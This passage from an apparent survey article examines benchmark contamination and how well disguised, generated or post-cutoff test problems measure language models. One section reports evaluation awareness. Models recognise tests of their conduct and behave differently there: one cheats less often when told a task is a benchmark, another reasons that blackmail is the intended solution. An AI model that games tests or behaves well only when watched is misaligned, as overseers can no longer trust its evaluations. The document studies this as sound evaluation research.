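| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

If memorisation explained these losses, they should have been larger on picoCTF than on NYU-CTF. When the researchers gave the models only the puzzle descriptions, Opus 4.7 produced the exact hidden string for 7.4% of picoCTF puzzles, but no model produced one for NYU-CTF.

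The way Benkraouda and colleagues chose the puzzles offers a simpler explanation. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle, and only its successes went into the second round. A model with a 75% chance of solving each puzzle would lose 25 points on average in that round, even if the puzzles were unchanged. NYU-CTF is the harder set, so success there probably depended more on luck. Giving the models the unchanged puzzles again would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance. The puzzle sets also seem to be small, since a loss of 7.7 points corresponds to failing one puzzle in 13.

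### Memorised fixes and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of whether models can fix real software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a project's code and an issue, which reports a bug or a missing feature. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove unclear or unfair ones.

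OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and contamination was one of its two reasons. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per problem trying to get three other models to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2 produced the original developers' fix after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix when given only the problem's ID.

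This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised their scores. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models such as o3-mini did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. They could have done worse because they had memorised SWE-bench issues or because the outside issues were harder.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features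 that the description left out. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. About 82 of the chosen problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some tests are also too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong.

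Disguising a problem is meant to counter memorised fixes, and faulty tests have to be repaired separately. But a faulty test can make memory more useful. One problem from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. It may have learned this from Django's release notes, which would be background knowledge rather than memorisation. Either way, an equally good programmer who didn't know Django's later history would probably have failed.

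OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Developers write bug reports and tests to help each other, often during long discussions, so the tests don't always fairly grade a solution written from the bug report.

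### Making simple programs more complex

Evaluators can start with simple problems that already have good tests, instead of problems from real projects, and make the code more like real software. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) introduces GeneBench, a tool that does this through 22 kinds of change, including renaming variables, adding nested loops and calling outside libraries. GeneBench repeatedly combines these changes and discards any result that fails the original tests or becomes too hard to read.

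Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on programs from four benchmarks. The models lost an average of 35.2% of their original scores. The average loss was 14.9% when they had to work out a program's input from its output, and 60.5% when they had to translate Python into Java. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 7.3% across all the tasks.

Much of this fall probably reflects extra work, because a longer program takes more translating even for someone who has never seen the original. Also, when the task is to predict an output, a memorised answer would still be right.

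The added complexity isn't always realistic either. One original program is a short function that trims text and capitalises its last letter. The GeneBench version moves part of the work to another file and runs it in a separate thread. It also performs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and ignores the result. Real programs use threads and statistics libraries for a reason, but here the solver has to work out that the additions do nothing, as with the irrelevant clauses in the kiwi problem.

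Chen and colleagues argue that GeneBench scores can indicate how well models handle real software. They compared the scores with results on 94 problems from SWE-bench, where models fixed an average of 17.6%. The averages on the two sets of GeneBench repair problems were 45.3% and 20.6%, closer to the SWE-bench average than the 66.4% and 32.1% on the original versions. But any change that made the original problems harder would have brought the averages closer to the SWE-bench result.

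Results for individual models show how weak the match is. GPT-4o fixed 21% of the GeneBench problems made from ClassEval but 47.9% of the SWE-bench problems. DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct fixed 38% and 10.6%, respectively.

Comparing how the models rank is a better check. Two of them could not produce valid fixes for SWE-bench, apparently because they can't take in enough text. For the other 11, the rank correlation with SWE-bench is 0.56 for the original HumanEval problems and 0.68 for the GeneBench versions. For ClassEval, it is about 0.36 with either version. With only 11 models, these correlations are no real evidence that the more complex programs predict SWE-bench performance better than the simple ones.

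### Shorter requests

Evaluators can also rewrite the description instead of the code. SWE-bench issues can be long and precise. One, about making a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, includes sample code, the current and expected output, and version numbers. Someone using a coding assistant might just type, "The diagrams ignore my type hints. Can you fix that?"

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a version of SWE-bench Verified in which the model starts with a short request instead of the full issue. The model can question a simulated user, played by another language model that has the full issue. The tests stay the same. According to *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), the short requests deliberately leave out critical details.

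Most disguises make a problem less like ordinary work, but a short request that leaves out details can make the wording both less familiar to the model and more like ordinary work, which raises ecological validity. The task also becomes harder, because the model has to notice what is missing and ask about it. Programmers have to do this too, so it is part of the ability being tested. The simulation is still easier than real work, where users don't always know the answers.

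Shortening the request may do little to stop a model from using a memorised fix, because the project's code stays the same. GPT-5.2 recalled one from only part of a sentence. Leaving out details could even increase the advantage of a contaminated model, which may have memorised them and not need to ask. Evaluators could check for this by counting how often a model supplies a missing detail that it could not have got from the code or the user.

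### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The developers who run an open-source project, known as maintainers, decide which changes to merge into its code. Their decisions are closer to a real outcome than automated test results are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

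On average, about 56% of the models' attempts passed the automated tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. After METR adjusted for this, the models' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality, so the automated tests missed a difference that matters to the people who maintain the code. METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get to revise. The newest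 model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote both the tasks and the conditions for merging a solution. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

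One FrontierCode task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

By the same standard, a maintainer would reject the version of `total_owed` with single-letter names, even though it passes every test. Programmers work with meaningful names and have to choose good ones themselves, so the original names are closer to most programming work. Renamed code is closer to jobs such as analysing compiled programs, which often lack the original names. Rewritten descriptions may be more realistic than the originals, since the full issue often contains more than a user would type.

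Whether developers accept a change is also an imperfect criterion. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that developers merged 61.4% of 387 AI-written changes to the files that control how software is built. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 attempted fixes by five coding agents. Projects merged many of these but closed or left open a substantial fraction, sometimes because of timing or workflow rather than faulty code. These rates aren't comparable with METR's, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and may discard poor results before anyone else sees them.

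Some maintainers also reject changes because of who or what wrote them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who closed proposed changes because they objected to AI-written code, or whose only explanation was that the change looked AI-generated. An evaluator who counted those decisions would partly be measuring attitudes to AI, so it matters that METR's reviewers didn't know who had written the code.

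## Problems generated or collected after training

Most of the disguises described so far start from a published problem, so the model may still have some memory of the original. Evaluators can avoid this by using problems the model can't have seen. They can generate new problems on demand with a program, write their own and keep them private, or collect natural problems, such as contest questions, that appeared after the model's training data ended. Developers can still train a model on similar problems, though, and the new problems may be harder or easier than the old ones.

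### How a generator builds a problem

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, described a program that builds seven kinds of reasoning problem from random graphs. An arithmetic problem starts as a tree. Each node at the bottom gets a random whole number from 1 to 10, and each node above gets a random operation to apply to the nodes below it. The program then writes a sentence for each node and asks for the value at the top:

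> The value of A is 7. The value of B is 2. The value of C is 3. The value of D is 2. E is the sum of A and B. F is the product of C and D. G is E minus F. What is the value of G?

The program calculates each node's value as it builds the tree, so it produces the answer, 3, along with the problem. The evaluator can make the problem harder by adding levels or branches, linking extra nodes, inserting irrelevant sentences or shuffling the sentences. Extra levels reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance the most.

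Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of different trees:

$$k^{\frac{w^{d-1}-1}{w-1}}\times n^{\,w^{d-1}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels, $w$ the number of branches below each node, $k$ the number of operations and $n$ the number of possible starting values. The table applies it to DyVal's four difficulty settings, with $k = 6$ and $n = 10$.

| Setting | Levels | Branches | Starting numbers | Different problems |
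|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 600 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 million |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.3 trillion |
| Hardest | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 trillion |

A developer could easily train a model on all 600 of the easiest problems. Different names or irrelevant sentences would make the text look new, but the sums would be the same. So a generator prevents memorisation only if it can produce enough different problems.

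Three models that had done very well on published benchmarks (phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) scored 0 on all seven DyVal tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data as possible reasons. But some of the tasks have only two possible answers, and random guessing would score about 50% on those tasks, so it's more likely that the models didn't give their answers in the required format.

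*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides problem generators for 44 tasks, including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each generator takes a few settings, such as the number of disks, and a random seed, which is a number that fixes all the random choices. Where a puzzle has several solutions, a solver program finds them all and the evaluator accepts any of them. For example, it accepts either of the two ways to place four queens on a four-by-four chessboard so that none attacks another.

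BeyondBench also checks that the answer fits within the model's output limit. Moving a full tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, at about 12 tokens each, so eight disks need about 3,060 tokens and ten need about 12,276. If the answer would be too long, the program makes the problem a fifth smaller and checks again.

Models can't easily look up the answers to generated problems. Web search raised GPT-5's score on a set of published MATH problems from 78.2% to 94.6%, but it raised the model's score on the hardest tasks in BeyondBench, which generates its problems, only from 50.3% to 51.8%.

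Srivastava and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks overstate reasoning ability, because models that score above 90% on GSM8K get only about 50% on generated tasks. However, that comparison uses BeyondBench's hardest tasks, and a large Sudoku is much harder than a GSM8K word problem. Most people would also use a computer to solve it. When GPT-5 could write and run code, its score on these tasks rose to 67.2%.

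### Training for a test that never repeats

To see whether developers could still prepare a model for the test, Srivastava and colleagues generated 66,000 training problems with seed 123 and tested models on problems from seed 42. The table compares the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with its results after training on the actual questions from two published tests.

| Test | Training problems | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of errors removed |
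|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The test's own questions | 83.2 | 99.1 | 95% |
| MATH | The test's own questions | 52.4 | 97.8 | 95% |
| BeyondBench | Other problems from the same generators | 36.12 | 57.4 | 33% |

Generating new problems prevented the near-perfect scores that come from training on the test itself, but the 21-point gain on BeyondBench was still large enough to mislead anyone comparing models. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4%, higher than the 53.4% scored by the untrained Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times its size. The true gain may be larger, because the trained model's scores on the easy, medium and hard tasks average 62.1%.

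Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, the kind their benchmark is meant to measure. But the model could also have become familiar with these 44 tasks without getting better at anything else. Gulliksen made the same distinction about coaching.

Learning the answer format can't explain much of the gain, since about 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were in an accepted format before training. Repeated problems might explain a little more. Srivastava and colleagues say the two seeds produced no overlapping problems, and they count over $10^{18}$ versions of the Tower of Hanoi. But much of that variety comes from the letters that label the pegs. There are only 27 ways to arrange three disks on three pegs, and 6,561 to arrange eight. The test probably repeated some training positions with different labels.

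Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 28 points on the easy tasks, 38 on the medium ones and 12 on the hard ones. When the researchers drew more than half of the training problems from the hard tasks, the gain on those tasks rose only to about 15 points. They conclude that the skills don't transfer between levels of difficulty. But both training sets included all three levels, so the results don't show how the model does on a kind of problem it hasn't practised.

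A better test would leave one task, such as Sudoku, out of training. If a model trained on all the other tasks improved at Sudoku, it must have learned something more general. Evaluators could also test the model on larger puzzles than those in training, or use a different test. A second copy of the model, trained on the same number of unrelated problems, would show how much of the improvement came from practice at answering questions of any kind.

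Zhu and colleagues trained Llama2-13B-chat on DyVal problems, and its scores rose on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K. Two of the six involved dynamic programming (solving a problem by building on the solutions to smaller ones), which the training had not included. This is some evidence that the model learned a more general skill. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the benchmarks may resemble DyVal problems. A GSM8K question, for example, can be drawn as a tree with two or three levels.

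Training on other mathematics problems did not seem to improve scores on BeyondBench. A version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra mathematical training scored 48.5%, and the ordinary version scored 53.4%. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that such training harms algorithmic reasoning. But formatting errors could explain much of the difference, because on the hard tasks the mathematical version gave only 78% of its answers in an accepted format, compared with nearly 100% for the ordinary version.

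### Problems dated after training

LiveCodeBench records when each programming-contest problem came out, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Some models do worse on the later problems, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that the models had memorised earlier ones. LiveBench similarly uses questions based on recent material in several subjects.

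The later problems could also be harder. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly by having o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did worse on the later problems in the original wording, but on the rewritten problems neither model's performance clearly fell after its training cutoff.

If the later problems had been harder, the fall should have remained after the rewriting. Its disappearance suggests that the models benefited from having seen the earlier problems in their original wording. But the rewriting could also have evened out the difficulty, for instance by making some of the later problems clearer.

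Zhang and colleagues focus on a different lesson, that a test may be contaminated even if scores don't fall. They took mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and had o4-mini turn their theorems into 1,643 questions, each requiring more than five steps. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher (95% interval: 0.6 to 3.8) on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may have contained more trivial results, which made the questions easier.

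The pattern changed when models had to fill in blanks in the abstracts of papers from the same fields. In one set, Llama-3.1-405B correctly filled in 48.1% of the blanks for papers from before its training cutoff and 42.9% for later ones. Scores for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about 4 points. On 400 papers from the main collection, three newer models' scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With about 2,000 blanks, differences that small could be due to chance.

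Zhang and colleagues then tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on questions from 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions a model had written from the paper. So a model may have been trained on the source of a question without having an obvious advantage on it.

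A fall in scores after a model's training cutoff can also reflect missing background knowledge. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 points worse on questions about news events from Wikipedia that were dated after its cutoff than on questions about earlier ones. Without web access, a model has no information about the later events, so this fall doesn't show that it had memorised the earlier questions.

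Comparing two models with different training cutoffs, another form of difference-in-differences, can help separate memorisation from changes in difficulty. Suppose one model's training data ends in June and another's ends in December. If both do worse on problems from July onwards, the problems probably became harder. If the first model's score falls in July and the second's in January, memorisation is a much better explanation.

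Collections of newly published problems tend to be small, because evaluators can use only problems that came out after the model's training cutoff. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5, without web search, scored 72.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 68.4% on the 2025 one. Each year's exam has 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. The collections also go out of date, since the next model's training data may include their problems.

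### Keeping the problems private

Private tests don't have to change when a new model comes out, as long as the questions stay secret. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether private tests stay useful for longer. They analysed 60 benchmarks and considered a benchmark saturated when it could no longer reliably distinguish the top five models. To measure this, they calculated

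$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. $S$ is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues counted a value of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

One study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones. It concludes that keeping the questions secret isn't enough to prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are too few to show much. Saturation is also different from contamination. Equally good models will get similar scores even on a secret test, so this result doesn't show that private tests fail to prevent memorisation.

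Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, partly because their formula gives larger tests lower saturation scores for the same model results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the formula gives about 0.86 for a test with 400 questions and 0.47 for one with 10,000. Older benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, although the simple comparison by age was not statistically significant. The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46.

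Private tests have drawbacks too. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so keeping them secret depends on trusting the developer. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes, the way OpenAI did with the public questions in SWE-bench Verified. And developers can still train models on similar questions if they know what kind of problem the test contains.

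### Problems that look like tests

A model may be able to tell that a problem like the DyVal example comes from a test, because someone shopping for cloth wouldn't ask for the value of G. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some planning domains even with all their names replaced. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that a situation is a test, is broader than recognising a familiar problem, because the model doesn't need to have seen the problem or anything like it.

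Models showed signs of recognising tests by 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes Claude 3 Opus remarking, unprompted, that it might be taking a test. It also cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its conduct and often identified their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

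Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the method. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in the internal activity of six open models, comparing real conversations with questions from a test of honesty. In a random pair with one of each, the best internal signal would identify the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet only 0.17% to 6.1% of the models' responses to the honesty test showed any sign of awareness in their text, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous.

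An evaluator who relied only on what models write would therefore probably underestimate how often models detect tests. The internal signal is not conclusive either, because it might partly reflect the differences in topic and style between honesty-test questions and ordinary conversations.

Anthropic's internal measurements of Claude Mythos Preview showed the model suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main tests of its conduct, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's report on the model. A stricter measure counts only transcripts in which awareness of being tested appears to have influenced a choice. On that measure, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% and 43% figures measure different things, so they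 don't show a trend.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the benchmark it was taking.

Recognising a test matters more when the test measures conduct than when it measures skill. A learner driver who knows an examiner is in the car still can't park unless they have learned how, but any driver can keep to the speed limit while someone is watching. Similarly, a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems unless it remembers or finds the answers, though it could do badly on purpose. A test of conduct is meant to show what a model will do when it believes the consequences are real, and a model that has noticed the test may not believe that.

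Anthropic did not report full results from three artificial scenarios that tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the conduct of another Anthropic model because the model commented so often on being tested.

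The evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of any effect.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models an artificial task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line added, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

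Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind research in which Gemini recognised that some scenarios were artificial. It behaved unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was obviously the intended solution. Such behaviour would make an artificial scenario a misleading test even if the model wasn't trying to look good.

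Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use. In the tests, a model working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six were less likely to behave acceptably in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was for.

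When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly. Stating the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may also explain the size of peralice's effect, since the added line described what the benchmark measured. An evaluator who removes every sign that a problem is a test could still get unrepresentative behaviour if the model misunderstands the task.

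## Do disguised scores predict performance on natural tasks?

Suppose an evaluator tests five models on a benchmark, a disguised version of it, and a sample of real office jobs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Original (% right) | Disguised (% right) | Office jobs (% done acceptably) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 85 | 66 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 61 | 35 |
| D | 72 | 50 | 50 |
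| E | 60 | 42 | 30 |

Disguising the problems lowers every model's score by 18 to 22 points but leaves their ranking unchanged. Neither version of the test is much help in choosing a model for office work, since B is best at the office jobs and D, which ranks fourth on both versions, comes second.

Agreement on scores, agreement on order and prediction of an outside result are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one may be of little use in judging the others. Most of the available evidence is about order.

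### Measuring agreement on order

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. The differences between the original test and the office jobs are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares sum to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The correlation between the original test and the disguised version is 1.

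Since the two versions put the models in the same order, they must predict the order on the office jobs equally well. A disguise can improve the prediction of rankings only if it changes the rankings. If the versions agree closely but not perfectly, there is still a limit on how differently they can predict. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two versions and $a$ the correlation between the original and the outside result. The correlation between the disguised version and the outside result must then lie in the range

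$$ar\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$$

Xiao and Cheng's reworded benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the originals. If the originals correlated at 0.5 with some natural task, the reworded versions would correlate with it at between 0.43 and 0.57 for the same models, so rewording could hardly change how well the benchmarks predict performance on that task. For the newly written HellaSwag questions, the correlation with the originals was lower ($r$ = 0.862). Under the same assumption, their correlation with the task could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.87, so they could predict performance much better or much worse than the original questions.

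The average fall in scores has no effect on any of this. What matters is how much the fall varies between models. Suppose the abilities of some similar models have a standard deviation of 5 points, their gains from memorised answers have one of 3 points, and the handicaps that a disguise imposes on them have one of 6. If the gains and handicaps are unrelated to ability, the original score correlates with ability at

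$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+3^2}}=0.86$$

and the disguised score at

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+6^2}}=0.64$$

So the disguise makes the test a worse predictor even though it removes every memorised answer. If we swap the 3 and the 6, the disguise makes the test a better predictor. Both kinds of variation occur in practice. The model whose developers had deliberately contaminated it with GSM8K fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng reworded the questions, and random strings lowered GPT-5's planning score by a quarter but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%.

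### Why most tests agree

A larger and better trained model tends to do better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate. Partial correlation is a way of asking what two tests share apart from this general ability:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the test, $y$ is the natural task and $z$ is a measure of general ability. Suppose the test and the task each correlate with general ability at 0.9 and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will be high, at 0.81, but their partial correlation controlling for $z$ will be zero.

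Someone who only wants to pick a good model can use the correlation of 0.81, whatever its cause. But a claim that the test measures planning or arithmetic requires the partial correlation, because a spelling test might have predicted the task just as well.

The correlation between two tests also depends on how much the models differ in ability. If both tests measure the same ability with random errors of 5 points, their scores will correlate at 0.90 among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, but at only 0.26 if the standard deviation is 3. Published correlations mostly come from collections that include very weak models, whereas a buyer is usually choosing between a few strong ones.

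### Image classifiers keep their order

The best evidence for trusting models' rankings over their scores comes from image recognition. When Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures in 2019, accuracy fell but the models' ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka report several similar results, including one in which 16 models trained on ImageNet kept nearly the same ranking on other image-classification tasks.

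ImageNot, a more distant alternative to ImageNet, provides a harder test. Salaudeen and Hardt trained models on it using six well-known learning algorithms that had each raised the best score on ImageNet. Absolute accuracy was very different on the two datasets, but the algorithms produced similar gains and ranked in the same order. They argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark such as ImageNet to track engineering progress. On this view, a score of 80% means little by itself, but a new method that beats an old one on the benchmark will probably beat it elsewhere.

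This is good evidence about image classifiers, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another. When experts gave each ImageNet picture all the labels that fitted it, some models' advantage over others shrank, though the ranking stayed largely the same. That may matter to a buyer who pays more for the better model.

The argument may also not apply to language models. ImageNet comes with a standard training set, so every model in the comparison could be trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and one may include the test while another filters it out. This uneven contamination can change how the models rank. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained each algorithm from scratch, which removes anything learned from ImageNet but is impossible with a finished commercial model.

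### Generated questions and the tests they imitate

*YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to write test questions from documents. To check the tool, its developers gave it a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven MMLU subjects and had it write new questions in the MMLU style. They tested eight models on both the new questions and the original ones. When they averaged each model's scores across the seven subjects, the models ranked in the same order on both sets (a rank correlation of 1). But across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the Pearson correlation between the two scores was 0.38 and the rank correlation was 0.30.

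The scores for individual subjects explain the contrast. This table gives the eight models' average score on four of the subjects, and the rank correlation between the two sets of questions for each subject.

| Subject | MMLU (% right) | Generated questions (% right) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 | 0.81 |
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 | 0.88 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 | 0.92 |
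| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 | 0.93 |

The models therefore stay in roughly the same order within each subject. The 0.38 is low mainly because the generated questions changed how hard the subjects are. Social science went from the easiest of the four subjects on MMLU to the hardest, and virology went from the hardest to the second easiest. The generated questions are fairly good for comparing models but nearly useless for identifying a model's weakest subject.

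The perfect correlation is partly luck. On the generated questions, the older Qwen 72B and the newer Qwen2.5 7B averaged within 0.3 points of each other, and each average has a standard error of about 1 point. A second batch of questions could easily have reversed their order. The matching order shows only that the new test agrees with MMLU, which is itself a test, but *YourBench* treats it as confirmation that the new test is valid.

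*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared generated and human-written questions about the same passages, using 12 public datasets and 13 models. Agreement between the two depended heavily on which model generated the questions and on whether they were multiple choice. The table shows rank correlations with the human-written questions.

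| Model that wrote the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The weakest question-writing model produced a multiple-choice test that barely agreed with the human-written one. gpt-4.1-mini instead wrote long, detailed questions, and nearly every model got nearly all of them right, so the scores were little use for ranking models. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. A generated question can therefore be easier than the one it replaces, so evaluators shouldn't assume that new questions make a test stricter.

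Llama-4-Maverick's 0.92 may be slightly too high. The model also rewrote many of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong options to most of them, so the two tests were partly written by the same model. The results changed little when other models did the rewriting, which suggests that the effect is small.

A harder comparison used questions generated from textbooks to imitate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83, though the researchers had not matched the topics of the questions. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 were sound and had correct answers.

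### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

None of this shows that new questions predict anything better than the old ones did. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this directly by comparing four commonsense benchmarks with a revised version of each to see which version better predicted how 23 models did on eight other tasks.

WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene continues. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of ordinary objects. Two of the revisions paraphrase the questions, so they count as disguises here. The other two are repairs that only remove faulty questions, so a model that has memorised the remaining questions keeps its advantage.

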